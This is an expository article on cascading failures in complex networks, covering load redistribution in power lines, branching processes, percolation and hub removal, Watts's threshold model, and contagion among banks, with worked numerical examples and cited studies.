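# Cascading failure in complex networks: how it spreads, how to assess it and how to limit it

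## What a cascading failure is and what kinds there are

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a sequence of failures in which each failure causes others or makes them more likely. Power grids, road networks, chemical plants and computer networks can all fail this way. In 2003 a blackout spread across the whole Italian peninsula, lasted 12 hours and affected about 56 million people. In 2015 a store of nitrocellulose in Tianjin, China, ignited by itself, and the fires and explosions that followed killed 165 people. After a bridge on the I-85 highway in Atlanta collapsed in 2017, its traffic moved to other roads and jammed them. Zhao, Cai and colleagues group these accidents together in *Failure dependence and cascading failures* because in each one a failure at one point spread to parts that depended on it.

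Definitions of cascading failure differ. For blackouts, a task force of the IEEE, the professional body of electrical engineers, proposed defining it as a sequence of dependent failures that leaves the power system weaker at each step (*Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis*, 2008). The first failure can be random, but every later one has a causal link to what came before. The link may be electrical, or it may run through a protection relay (a device that disconnects equipment when it detects a fault) or an operator who misreads the situation. Some European projects use a narrower definition, given in *Cascading Failure*, an entry in the infrastructure protection glossary CIPedia, which covers only failures that cross from one infrastructure into another. That would exclude a traffic jam that spreads from road to road, so the broader definition is better for assessing a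 single system. A cascade can also be small. Under the IEEE definition that ps-wiki's *Cascading Outage* (2025) reproduces, some cascades stop before any customer loses power.

### Five lines that share a load

Suppose five parallel power lines share a load of 100 equally, so that each carries 20. If one fails, the other four must carry 25 each. If each line can carry at most 24, all four will fail too. If each can carry 26, the four will hold, but if a second line fails before anyone repairs the first, the remaining three will have to carry 33.3 each and will also fail.

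Load is what a component carries, and capacity is the most it can carry before it fails. Tolerance is the spare capacity as a fraction of the normal load. Lines with a capacity of 24 have a tolerance of 20%, and lines with a capacity of 26 have 30%. The outcome flips at 25%. More generally, *n* equal lines survive the loss of *k* of them only if their tolerance is at least *k*/(*n* − *k*), which for five lines means 25% for one loss and 67% for two. (Real grids do not divide load so evenly, but the logic carries over.)

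At a capacity of 26, the first failure makes each of the other lines carry a quarter more, but no cascade follows. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues distinguish failure dependence, which is a standing relationship between parts, from a cascade, which is an event that the relationship may or may not produce. An assessor who finds dependence in a system still has to show that it is strong enough to keep a chain of failures going.

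### Telling a cascade from other multiple failures

Suppose each of the five lines has a 1% chance of failing by itself on a given day. If the failures were independent, the probability of all five failing that day would be one in ten billion. With a capacity of 24, any single failure brings down the rest, so the probability of losing all five is about 4.9%, the chance that at least one fails by itself. Standard reliability methods assume independent events, so the IEEE task force concluded that they do not apply to cascades.

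An ice storm that snaps all five lines would leave the same damage without a cascade. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail from one shared cause and none of them makes another fail. Xie, Lundteigen and Liu note in *Common cause failures and cascading failures in technical systems* that both kinds can disable several components at once or within a short interval, so timing does not show which has occurred. According to their slides, *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, a common cause acts on all the affected components, whereas the cause of a cascade acts on the first component and the rest fail through a series of interactions. A useful test is whether the second part would have failed if the first had kept working. It would have in the ice storm but not in the overload.

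Whether failures share a common cause or cascade determines which protection to spend money on. According to *Safety barriers against common cause failure and cascading failure*, protecting against common causes requires removing whatever exposes several components to the same cause, while protecting against cascades requires interrupting the path from one component to the next. For example, a sixth line on the same pylons would add capacity against an overload but do very little against ice.

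Lines can also fail together by coincidence. With the same 1% daily chance of failure, two or more of the five lines fail independently on about one day in a thousand, or roughly once every three years. At a capacity of 26, losing two lines overloads the other three. An event can therefore begin as a coincidence or a common-cause failure and continue as a cascade, so the investigator has to classify each step separately.

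### Nodes, links and an example network

Five parallel lines are easy to work out by hand because every line affects every other in the same way. Larger systems need to be mapped as networks, in which a node is a component, a link is a connection between two components, and the degree of a node is the number of links it has.

The simplest model is the random network, also known as the Erdős–Rényi model, in which chance alone decides where the links go. A random network with 1,000 nodes and an average of 4 links per node (its average degree) has 2,000 links, because each link joins two nodes. The number of links per node follows a Poisson distribution (Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes, 2007, *Critical phenomena in complex networks*), so about 800 of the nodes have between two and six links, about 18 have none, and the best connected has around a dozen.

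Nearly all of these nodes can reach one another. A connected group that contains a sizeable share of all nodes is called a giant component. In the example network, the giant component has about 980 of the 1,000 nodes. The other 20 or so are the nodes without links and perhaps one isolated pair.

In a scale-free network, by contrast, the degrees follow a power law, so most nodes have few links and a few nodes, the hubs, have very many. Dorogovtsev and colleagues hold that the great majority of real networks, including the internet, have a skewed distribution with many hubs. The random network is a baseline that keeps the arithmetic simple, and anyone who applies its results to a real system should first check that system for hubs.

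### Why a propagation rate of one is the dividing line

The propagation rate is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If the rate is 0.5, one failure causes half a failure on average, which causes a quarter, and so on, for an average total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. For any rate *r* below one, the average total is 1/(1 − *r*), which is 10 failures at a rate of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At a rate of 2, the series 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … has no finite sum, and only the size of the system limits the cascade.

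Mathematicians call this a branching process. If a failed node in the example network brings down each of its working neighbours with probability *p*, the propagation rate is 4*p*. Nodes in the network have four links on average, but a node that the failure reaches along a link has an average of five, because well-connected nodes are easier to reach. One of the five leads back to where the failure came from, which leaves four along which it can spread. The rate therefore crosses the dividing line of 1 at *p* = 0.25. With *p* at 0.2, the rate is 0.8 and an average cascade takes down five nodes. With *p* at 0.3, the rate is 1.2 and a single failure has about a 31% chance of growing into a cascade that takes down some 300 nodes.

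That leaves a 69% chance that the cascade dies out early, even though the rate is above one. A few harmless incidents therefore do not show that a system is safe. Cascades can also be large when the rate is below one. At a rate of 0.9, about 41% of cascades end with the first failure, but the average size is 10 failures, so some of the others must be much larger.

Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, simulated the process on systems of 100,000 and 200,000 nodes, with rates from 0.9 to 1.1. At rates below one, cascades beyond a certain size became exponentially rare. At a rate of one, the sizes followed a power law in which cascades a hundred times larger were only about ten times rarer. Above one, almost all cascades either stayed small or destroyed a large share of the network.

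In a system with several kinds of component, failures of one kind can cause failures of another, so each combination needs its own average. Suppose each failure in a power grid causes on average 0.5 further failures in the grid and 0.8 in the communication network that controls it, and each communication failure causes 0.5 in its own network and 0.8 in the grid. Each network looks safe by itself, with an average of 0.5, but across both networks each failure causes 1.3 more. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) handles the general case by arranging such averages in a matrix and taking its largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which failures multiply per round in the long run. The cascade is certain to die out if that eigenvalue is one or less.

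The propagation rate can change during a cascade, so an average over the early failures can be too low for the late ones. In the five-line example with a capacity of 26, the first failure causes no others and the second causes three. The IEEE task force describes the same tendency in blackouts, where the system usually comes under more stress as events accumulate, making each further failure more likely.

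### What a failed part passes on

A large network has too many possible sequences of failures to test them all. With 1,000 components, there are 1,000 possible single failures but about a billion sequences of three, and the IEEE task force notes that large blackouts can involve tens to hundreds of events. An assessor therefore needs a model. The right model depends on how failure spreads from one part to the next, so the first step of any assessment is to identify what a failed part passes on to others.

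The failure of a single substation can spread in five ways. It may cut a town off from the rest of the grid (lost connection). The substation may catch fire and damage the transformer beside it (exposure to failure). Its current may move to other lines (extra load). A telephone exchange that ran on its power loses its supply (lost support). If its instruments keep sending the control room an old reading, the operators act on that reading (wrong information).

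| What the failed part passes on | Model that fits | What the model calculates | Real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lost connection | Percolation | How many nodes can fail before the giant component disappears | Routers on the internet |
| Exposure to failure | Threshold models | Whether enough neighbours have failed, or done enough damage, to bring a node down | Chemical storage in Tianjin, 2015 |
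| Extra load | Load redistribution | Which parts exceed their capacity once the load has moved | Transmission grids; roads around Atlanta, 2017 |
| Lost support | Interdependent networks | How far failures travel back and forth between systems that need each other | Power and communication networks in Italy, 2003 |
| Wrong information | Contagion models, with thresholds or a branching process | How many receivers accept a message and pass it on | Hashtags on Twitter |
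| Several of these, or unknown | Branching process | Whether each failure causes more or less than one other | Line outages in power grids |

Other papers use broader categories. Zhao and colleagues recognise two types of dependence, direct damage and the redistribution of load. They find that direct damage dominates in clusters of chemical plants and redistribution in power grids and traffic, while subsea oil and gas systems show both. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) traces cascades within a single network to overload, to direct dependence of one node on another, or to the number of working neighbours a node has left. Neither scheme has a separate category for wrong information. The closest match is a remark by Valdez and colleagues that threshold models might describe how a hashtag spreads, since data suggest that people pass one on only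 after several of their contacts have. The table's row on wrong information is therefore the least well supported, because a hashtag is not an error and models of overloaded lines include nothing like a receiver who checks a message before acting on it.

When failure spreads through overload, the order in which parts fail affects the final damage, because each failure moves the load again and may relieve a line that was about to fail. When it spreads through fixed dependencies, the final damage depends only on those dependencies and the initial failures. Kornbluth and colleagues tested the effect of order on a simplified model of the western US grid, keeping the grid and line capacities the same. When they removed all overloaded lines at once, the largest blackouts typically took out about 40% of the lines. When they removed only the most overloaded line and recalculated each time, the figure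 was 6%. A percolation model would miss this difference, and even a load model can estimate damage several times too high or too low if it gets the order wrong. The real order depends partly on how long an overloaded line takes to heat up and sag, and so on how much slack there is between failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow called the absence of such slack tight coupling.

A network's wiring diagram may also be the wrong map for tracing a cascade. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph that is not the Actual Grid Topology* (2015) uses a graph that links two components if the failure of one tends to lead to the failure of the other, even if they are far apart on the ground. The wiring diagram is the right map when failures spread through lost connections, but when they spread through extra load, an assessor who looks only at the neighbours of a failed line can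 miss the one that fails next.

Large blackouts, such as the one in North America in 2003, usually combine several mechanisms, but the IEEE task force observed that most analysis had dealt with only one at a time. A branching process avoids this problem because it doesn't represent mechanisms at all. It needs much less data than a detailed simulation and can predict how many parts will fail, but not which ones. The models in the other rows each represent a mechanism in simplified form. Valdez and colleagues warn that these models show what kinds of behaviour are possible but do not give precise predictions for a particular system. A grid operator deciding which line to reinforce still needs the engineering details of that grid.

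## Testing whether a network stays connected when parts fail

Percolation is the model to use when a failed part affects others by disconnecting them, and it needs only a map of the network. The assessor deletes some of the nodes, along with their links, and checks whether a giant component remains. The percolation threshold is the share of working nodes below which there is no giant component. If the threshold is 10%, nine nodes in ten can fail at random before the giant component disappears. Newman's review *The structure and function of complex networks* (2003) suggests that the simplest indicator of resilience is the share of nodes in the largest component. Nodes outside it can reach only a few others.

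### How many nodes can fail at random

For the giant component to continue, a node reached by following a link must have at least two links on average, counting the one followed. If such nodes typically had no other link, the connected group would soon end.

Because well-connected nodes are easier to reach, this average has to weight each node by its degree. The result, called κ (kappa), is the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree. A giant component exists if κ exceeds 2. This is the Molloy–Reed condition, named after the mathematicians who derived it in 1995. *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2000) derived it independently by the argument above and used it to calculate how much random failure a network can withstand.

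A node reached along a link has κ − 1 onward links on average. If a share *f* of all nodes fails at random, only a share 1 − *f* of those links still lead to a working node. The giant component survives as long as (κ − 1)(1 − *f*) is greater than 1, so it can withstand the failure of any share of nodes below 1 − 1/(κ − 1). The threshold is 1, as for the propagation rate, but here a higher value is better. The formula assumes that nodes are linked at random, given their degrees, and that short loops are rare.

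In the example network of 1,000 nodes, the mean degree is 4 and the mean squared degree is 20, so κ is 5. The share that can fail is 1 − 1/4, or 75%, and the percolation threshold is 1/4. As a check, removing 75% of the nodes at random leaves a smaller random network with an average of one link per node, the point at which a random network loses its giant component.

An assessor has to calculate separately how many nodes stay connected before failures reach the threshold. Let *p* be the share of nodes that still work and *S* the share of the original nodes that are in the giant component. A node belongs to the giant component if it works and has at least one link to another node in that component. The number of such links follows a Poisson distribution with mean 4*S*, so the chance of having none is exp(−4*S*). This gives *S* = *p*(1 − exp(−4*S*)), which a computer can solve by trial and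 error.

| Nodes removed at random | Nodes still working | Nodes in the giant component |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | about 870 |
| 250 | 750 | about 705 |
| 500 | 500 | about 400 |
| 700 | 300 | about 95 |
| 750 | 250 | none |

At first, the network loses little more than the failed nodes themselves. With half of the nodes gone, 100 of the 500 working nodes have lost contact with the giant component, and after 700 failures about two thirds of the working nodes have. (The formulas describe very large networks. With only 1,000 nodes, the change at the threshold is less sharp, and a connected group of a few dozen nodes may remain.)

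### Why hubs help against random failure and hurt under attack

Suppose an engineer rewires the example network so that 50 hubs have 40 links each and the other 950 nodes have 2 each. The average degree is still about 4, but the mean squared degree rises from 20 to 84 and κ from 5 to 21.5. By the formula, 95% of the nodes can now fail at random before the network breaks apart. Most random failures hit nodes with only 2 links, and the surviving hubs keep the remaining nodes around them connected.

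Deleting the 50 hubs removes 5% of the nodes but about half of all link ends. A node reached by following a link then has about 0.5 onward links on average, so the giant component disappears.

A network that can lose more nodes before it falls apart may still be damaged more by moderate losses. If half of the nodes fail at random, the network with hubs keeps about 290 nodes in its giant component, compared with about 400 in the original network. The network with hubs keeps fewer because most of its nodes have only two links and are easy to cut off. An assessor should therefore calculate the size of the giant component at realistic levels of damage, as well as the threshold at which the network falls apart.

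In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with *k* links is inversely proportional to *k* raised to a fixed power, called the exponent. When the exponent is 3 or less, the largest hubs dominate the mean squared degree. Larger networks have larger hubs, so κ grows without bound as the network grows, and the share of nodes that can fail at random approaches 100%. For the internet, Cohen and colleagues assumed an exponent of about 2.5, at which κ is roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. With a million nodes, κ is about 100 and the network can lose 99% of them. With 1,000 nodes, κ is about 10 and the network can lose 89%.

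Their simulations, on networks of up to a million nodes, agreed with the theory. With an exponent of 3.5, the network fell apart after losing about half of its nodes. With an exponent of 2.5, a connected group shrank steadily but lasted until nearly all the nodes were gone.

The 99% figure assumes no limit on the size of hubs. Callaway, Newman and colleagues (2000) argue in *Network robustness and fragility* that real networks must have such a limit. They used the same exponent but made nodes with more than about 100 links increasingly rare, and found that the network could lose 83% of its nodes. That is still more than the random network can lose, but routers and substations have a limited number of ports, so 83% is the better guide for physical equipment.

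### Experiments on targeted removal

The best-known comparison of random and targeted node removal is by Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. They generated a random network and a scale-free network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, then removed nodes either at random or starting with the best connected. They measured the size of the largest component and the average distance between nodes, counted in steps. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random left the average distance unchanged, while removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. Targeted removal broke the network into fragments once about 18% of the nodes were gone.

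They repeated the test on maps of real networks. One map showed 6,209 of the internet's autonomous systems, which are networks run by a single organisation, such as an internet provider. Removing 2.5% of them at random did not change the distances between those that remained, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled those distances. The network broke into disconnected pieces when about 3% were removed in this targeted way. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up when the best-connected 6.7% were removed.

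Albert and colleagues report that the random network fell apart after losing 28% of its nodes, even when they chose the nodes at random. This is hard to accept, because a random network with four links per node still has an average of 2.9 after such a loss, far more than the one link it needs. The formula gives a threshold of 75%. The 28% figure is closer to what targeted removal would produce. According to the equations of Callaway and colleagues, deleting nodes in order of their original degree breaks up the example network after about 36% are removed. Albert and colleagues recalculated the degrees after every deletion, which does more damage per node. So random networks are also more vulnerable to targeted removal than to random failure, though by a much smaller margin than scale-free ones.

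*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) explains why targeted removal does so much damage by calculating how many links disappear along with the best-connected nodes. At an exponent of 2.5, the top 1% of nodes hold about a fifth of all link ends, so deleting them cuts about a fifth of the other nodes' links. The attack also removes the hubs that kept κ high. Because of these two effects, every scale-free network with an exponent above 2 has a breaking point under attack, including those that random failure almost never breaks.

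At the time, researchers disagreed about whether such networks were fragile. A group led by Andrei Broder had found that the web stayed connected even without any of its highly linked pages. Callaway and colleagues showed that both sides were describing the same result. At an exponent of 2.7, removing the top 1% of nodes destroys the giant component, which makes the network look fragile. But that 1% includes every node with more than 10 links, so removing only the few largest hubs would not destroy the component. The danger depends on whether an attacker or a shared fault could reach the whole 1%.

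### Whether the internet depends on central hubs

These formulas all assume that nodes with given degrees are linked at random, but engineers choose the links in the networks they build. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet*, examined Abilene, the backbone of a US academic network, whose operators published its exact layout. Its core was a sparse mesh of fast links between routers in 11 cities, and each router had few connections. Routers with many connections were found only at the edge, where losing one would cut off local users but leave the rest of the network intact.

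They attribute this layout to cost and hardware. A router can process only so much traffic, so the more connections it has, the less capacity it can give each one. Long cables are expensive, so engineers combine traffic onto a few fast ones. Doyle and colleagues compared small model networks with identical degrees. One with its hubs in the centre could carry about 4.9 billion bits per second. Another, with an Abilene-like core and its best-connected routers at the edge, could carry 576 billion, more than a hundred times as much. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (2005) argues that any high-performance network under these constraints would have a core of routers with few links.

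This is a serious objection, because κ depends only on the degrees, so it is the same for both model networks. It undermines the popular claim, recounted in *Lessons from "A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet's router-level topology"* (2019), that hubs were an "Achilles' heel" that the internet's engineers had missed.

A reply titled *The Internet may not be as vulnerable to centralized attacks as previously* appeared in October 2005 on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators. The writer agreed that the scale-free model fails for the internet, but had seen no refutation of the experiments that removed hubs from measured maps, and added that flawed sampling might have distorted those maps.

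Doyle and colleagues examined routers, whereas Albert and colleagues tested a map of autonomous systems. Among autonomous systems, the best-connected nodes do form a core, which *Redundancy and Robustness of the AS-level Internet topology and its models* (2004) describes as a "super traffic hub". The objection therefore does not apply to the test on autonomous systems, but each node removed in that test is a whole provider, and losing a provider is much rarer than a router breaking. Albert and colleagues blurred this distinction when they compared the 2.5% of autonomous systems they had removed with the 0.33% failure rate of routers.

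An assessor can run the test on the real map instead, because the formula ignores where the hubs are. The assessor deletes nodes in random order, repeats this many times, then deletes them in order of degree, recording the size of the largest component after each deletion.

### How common scale-free networks are

The second dispute is about whether real networks are scale-free. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) collected 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. For each, they fitted a power law to the highest node degrees, tested whether the fit was plausible and compared it with other distributions. They found that 49% of the data sets did not meet even their weakest definition of scale-free and that only 4% met the strictest. A log-normal distribution, which can also produce large hubs, fitted at least as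 well as a power law in 88% of cases.

Critics replied that this was the wrong test. Their main argument, as Holme summarises it in *Rare and everywhere* (2019), is that "scale-free" has a precise meaning only for infinitely large networks. A finite network could therefore fail a statistical test and still be scale-free, provided its degrees would approach a power law as it grew. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) tested this by checking whether smaller samples of a network change with size as the theory predicts, and found that in many networks they did. It also cites work by Voitalov and colleagues, who allowed departures from the power law among nodes with few links and concluded that scale-free networks are not rare. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) proposes a looser definition because part of a scale-free network is not itself strictly scale-free.

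The two sides largely use different definitions, and an assessor does not need to choose between them. The formula for random failure works with any set of degrees, so the assessor can calculate κ directly from the list of nodes and their links. The claim that random failure never breaks a scale-free network does not apply to real networks, because they are finite. Holme reports a widely shared view that whether a network has a heavy tail, meaning many nodes with very high degrees, matters more than whether that tail follows a power law.

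But heavy tails are not universal either. In Broido and Clauset's comparison, an exponential distribution, in which very large hubs are practically absent, fit better than the power law in 41% of data sets and worse in 33%. An assessor should therefore not assume that a system has hubs or the tolerance for random failure that comes with them.

### Why a connected network can still fail

In a percolation test, the assessor chooses which nodes to delete, and the deletions do not make other nodes fail. Nodes cut off from the giant component count as lost, but they do not overload or damage other nodes. (In coupled networks, by contrast, a node cut off in one network can make a node in the other fail.) If failures do spread, the test gives only a minimum for the damage.

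Failures can also make a network's routes too long for many purposes before the network breaks apart. In a well-connected random network, the number of steps between two nodes grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Cohen and colleagues argue that close to the point where the network breaks apart, this number grows with the square root of the size of the connected group. For a group of 10,000 nodes, this could mean on the order of a hundred steps instead of six or seven.

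Albert and Barabási's review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* (2001) deals only with network layout, though it acknowledges that robustness almost always depends on how a system behaves over time. The five parallel lines with a capacity of 24 each would pass the percolation test after one failure, because four lines still connect the two ends, but the extra load then brings down all four. Detecting this requires a model that tracks the load, so researchers have checked connectivity measures against simulated blackouts.

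## Testing whether failure spreads by exposure to failed neighbours

When a failed node can damage its neighbours, as a burning tank or a defaulting bank can, the assessor needs a threshold model. This kind of model gives each node a failure threshold, which is the share of its neighbours that must fail before it fails too.

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, set out the standard version. It starts with a random network in which one node, or a very small share of nodes, has failed. Every other node fails if the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches its threshold. Failed nodes stay failed, and the process ends when no remaining node meets this condition. Watts had fads and new technologies in mind as well as breakdowns, so his term for a node failing is "switches on".

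### Why a large cascade needs connected vulnerable nodes

After the first failure, each neighbour of the failed node has one failed neighbour. Short loops are rare in a large random network with few links per node, so at this stage hardly any node has two failed neighbours. The cascade can therefore grow only through nodes that fail after a single neighbour fails. Watts calls these nodes vulnerable and all others stable. With a failure threshold of 0.18, a node with five links is vulnerable because one failed neighbour is 20% of the total, while a node with six links is stable because one is only 17%.

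A single failure can cause a large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a giant component of their own. If they are scattered among stable nodes, the cascade soon reaches only stable nodes and stops. A percolation test that counts only the vulnerable nodes can therefore show whether this condition is met.

In the example network of 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 4, about 785 nodes have five links or fewer. When the failure spreads along a link to a vulnerable node, that node has 2.76 onward links on average, and 63% of those lead to another vulnerable node. Each early failure therefore causes 2.76 × 0.63 = 1.73 others on average. This propagation rate is above 1, so a single failure can start a large cascade.

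For a random network with average degree *z* and a threshold of 0.18, the rate equals *z* times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean *z* is at most 3. The limit is 3 rather than 5 because the failure arrives through one link, and weighting nodes by their onward links lowers the limit by one more. At an average degree of 4, the rate is 4 × 0.433 = 1.73. At an average degree of 7, it is 7 × 0.082 = 0.57, so a single failure cannot start a large cascade. About 300 of the 1,000 nodes are still vulnerable, but too few of them are linked to one another.

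The rate is above 1 for average degrees between about 1 and 5.8. Below this range the network is split into disconnected pieces, and above it most nodes have too many working neighbours for one failure to make them fail. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) gives a rule of thumb for the upper limit, 1 divided by the threshold, which is 5.6 here.

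For other degree distributions, the assessor multiplies each vulnerable node's degree by that degree minus one, adds up these products and divides the total by the sum of all degrees in the network. One failure can start a large cascade only if the result exceeds 1. If every node is vulnerable, this is the Molloy–Reed condition again.

Watts's equations also give the probability that a failure starts a large cascade. In the example network it is about 87%, the chance that the failure hits one of the roughly 650 nodes in the giant component of vulnerable nodes or a stable node next to one. The cascade then takes down about 980 nodes, nearly all the connected ones. By the time the vulnerable nodes have failed, most stable nodes have several failed neighbours and fail too. Watts found the same pattern in simulations with 10,000 nodes. He called it surprising and offered the explanation about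 stable nodes only as a plausible one.

### What small failures reveal about large ones

Near the lower edge of the window, cascades stop for lack of links. Their sizes follow a power law, so small, medium and large cascades all occur, and the medium ones give some warning of the large ones.

Near the upper edge, stable nodes stop most cascades almost at once. Rarely, a cascade gets past them, and the many links then carry it through the whole network. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 6.14. The entire network failed in one trial, and the cascade ended after a few failures in all the others. An operator could therefore see hundreds of minor incidents and have no warning that the whole network could fail.

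Near the lower edge, the best-connected nodes are far more likely than average ones to start a large cascade. Near the upper edge of a random network, however, all nodes have fairly similar degrees. Large cascades there are more likely to start at average nodes, which are much more common, so protecting only the best-connected nodes would achieve little.

The size of a particular cascade is hard to predict, even with full knowledge of the network. In *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, Ormerod and Evans (2011) simulated a threshold model and tried to explain cascade sizes from facts available before each cascade began. These facts explained 32% of the variance on random networks and 46% on scale-free ones.

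### Varied thresholds and varied degrees

So far every node has had the same threshold. Suppose instead that half the nodes have a threshold of 0.08 and half 0.28, so the average is still 0.18. At an average degree of 7, the propagation rate rises from 0.57 to about 3.2, and a single failure can now bring down the network. Nodes with the low threshold are vulnerable even with 12 links, so they fail easily and pass the failure to many others. Watts found the same effect with normally distributed thresholds, where a larger spread widened the window.

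Variation in degree has the opposite effect. In the rewired network, 50 hubs have 40 links each and the other 950 nodes have 2 links each. At a threshold of 0.18, only the nodes with 2 links are vulnerable, and the propagation rate is 1,900/3,900, or about 0.49, compared with 1.73 in the original network. Having few neighbours makes these nodes vulnerable but also gives them few links along which to spread failure, and a hub fails only after eight of its neighbours have failed. An initial failure at a hub is more serious, since it would bring down about 40 other nodes on average, but the cascade would normally stop there.

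Besides the average threshold, an assessor therefore needs to know whether some well-connected components have unusually low thresholds, because a few hundred of these can leave a network vulnerable even when the average is high.

### Several failures at once, and networks of limited size

Watts's condition assumes a vanishingly small initial failure in an infinitely large network. Relaxing either assumption makes cascades possible outside the window.

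*Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (2007), by James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane, replaces the single failure with a seed, meaning any share of nodes that fail at the start. Their method, which the University of Vermont's *Complex Networks, CSYS/MATH 303* (2010) sets as an exercise, repeats one calculation until the answer settles. It takes the current probability that a neighbour has failed, works out how many nodes would then reach their thresholds, and uses the result as the next probability. For a threshold of 0.18, the calculation gives these values:

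| Average degree | Vulnerable nodes per 1,000 | Propagation rate from one failure | Seed needed for a large cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 785 | 1.73 | a single node |
| 7 | about 300 | 0.57 | about 3 nodes per 1,000 |
| 10 | about 67 | 0.10 | about 12 nodes per 1,000 |

At degree 7, the network withstands any single failure in theory, but three failures per 1,000 nodes can bring it down. A common cause, such as an ice storm, can easily produce that many. Testing only single failures therefore misses the case that matters most for a densely linked system.

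Simulations on finite networks support this. Whitney (2009), in *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule*, used 4,500 nodes with an average degree of 11.5, where only nodes with four links or fewer were vulnerable. A seed of about 215 nodes, just under 5%, brought down the network in perhaps one run in five, while somewhat smaller seeds never did and somewhat larger ones always did. With seeds near the critical size, the number of new failures sometimes fell almost to zero and then rose again until the whole network had failed, so a drop in new failures does not prove that a cascade is over.

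In finite networks, even one failure can sometimes cause total collapse outside the window. In *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, Whitney simulated networks of 2,000 to 36,000 nodes. When nodes with up to five links are vulnerable, theory puts the window's upper limit at an average degree of 5.8, but total collapses still occurred near 6.5. They happened about once in several hundred attempts, and less often in larger networks. The cascade spread from one small group of vulnerable nodes to another when two failed nodes shared a stable neighbour, which then failed and was linked to the next group. Watts's method misses this route because it assumes there are no short loops.

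Whitney also found large differences between random networks of the same size and average degree, so averages are unlikely to show which network is at risk. Hurd and Gleeson (2012), in *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights*, expect weak conclusions from fitting a real network to a standard random model, because real networks often look very different. If a map of the network exists, it is better to run the threshold rule on that map, starting from each node in turn and then from groups of nodes that could fail together.

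The results should include the full range of cascade sizes. *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure* (2025) reports simulations on million-node networks whose parts differed in how easily failure spread. In one network, about a tenth of the starting nodes led to a large cascade and about another tenth to one of intermediate size, but the standard calculation revealed only the large one.

### When extra links protect a node

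In Watts's model, a new link gives failure another path to a node, but it also protects the node by making each existing neighbour a smaller share of the total. This protection exists only because the threshold is a share of neighbours. If a tank ignites whenever one neighbouring tank burns, intact neighbours do not protect it, and every extra neighbour adds risk. Infectious diseases also behave this way, which is why Pastor-Satorras and colleagues contrast them with threshold models.

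An assessor therefore has to find out whether a component responds to the share of its neighbours that have failed or to their number. The share plausibly matters when a component relies on several suppliers, and the number when the danger is heat, blast or a poisonous leak. The evidence for people is mixed. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe an experiment by Damon Centola in an online community, in which people were more likely to adopt a behaviour if two or three neighbours had adopted it, but a fourth made no further difference. This supports the idea that people need repeated exposure, but not that they have a strict threshold. Whether AI agents accept an error from one source or only from several also has to be tested.

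### Contagion among banks

Banks are the best-studied case in which links both protect a node and put it at risk. A bank that lends to many others loses little when one of them defaults, but it has more borrowers that could default. Gai and Kapadia (2008) built a threshold model of this in *Contagion in Financial Networks*. Each node is a bank and each link is a loan, directed because only the lender loses money if the borrower fails. A bank fails when its losses use up its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) points out that this is Watts's model on a network with directed links.

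Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 banks linked at random. Each held 20% of its assets as loans to other banks and had capital equal to 4% of its assets, so its failure threshold was 4/20, or 0.2. A single default ruins a bank that has split its loans among four borrowers, because it loses 5% of its assets, but a bank with six borrowers loses only 3.3% and survives.

For each average degree, Gai and Kapadia generated 1,000 networks, made one random bank fail in each and counted the cases in which more than 5% of banks defaulted. The chance of such contagion peaked at about 80% when banks had three to four borrowers on average. Above eight, it occurred in at most five of 1,000 networks, but every bank failed each time. When they lowered the banks' capital, contagion became more likely and also occurred at higher degrees. A recession that erodes capital everywhere could therefore make a safe system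 vulnerable again.

These results assume that loans form at random and do not change during the crisis, and that creditors recover nothing from a failed bank. When Gai and Kapadia allowed partial recovery, contagion became less likely, but the overall pattern remained. A more important assumption is that a bank lends the same total however many borrowers it has, and divides it equally among them. If total lending grows by a larger percentage than the number of borrowers, extra links only add risk. Gai and Kapadia consider that case implausible, but an assessor can check for it in a bank's accounts.

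They also added a second channel, in which a failed bank's other assets, such as mortgages, are sold and their price falls for every bank. In their version, selling a tenth of all such assets lowers the price by 10%. These assets make up 80% of each balance sheet, so a 5% price fall would wipe out capital equal to 4% of the balance sheet. On these figures, sales from about one bank in twenty would be enough to ruin all the rest, including banks that had lent nothing to the ones that failed.

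Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, find that the effect of dense connections depends on the size of the initial loss. If shocks are small enough, a more densely connected network, in which banks spread their debts over more creditors, is more stable. Above a certain shock size, the same connections spread the losses and make the system more fragile.

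For example, suppose ten banks have capital of 4 each, and one fails, leaving its creditors with a loss of 30. If the other nine share the loss equally, each loses 3.3 and all survive. If each bank instead owes money only to the next in a chain, the first creditor absorbs 4 and passes on 26, the second passes on 22, and seven more banks fail before the loss is fully absorbed. With a loss of 45, equal sharing costs each bank 5 and all nine fail. If the ten banks had formed two separate groups of five, the group without the initial failure would have survived.

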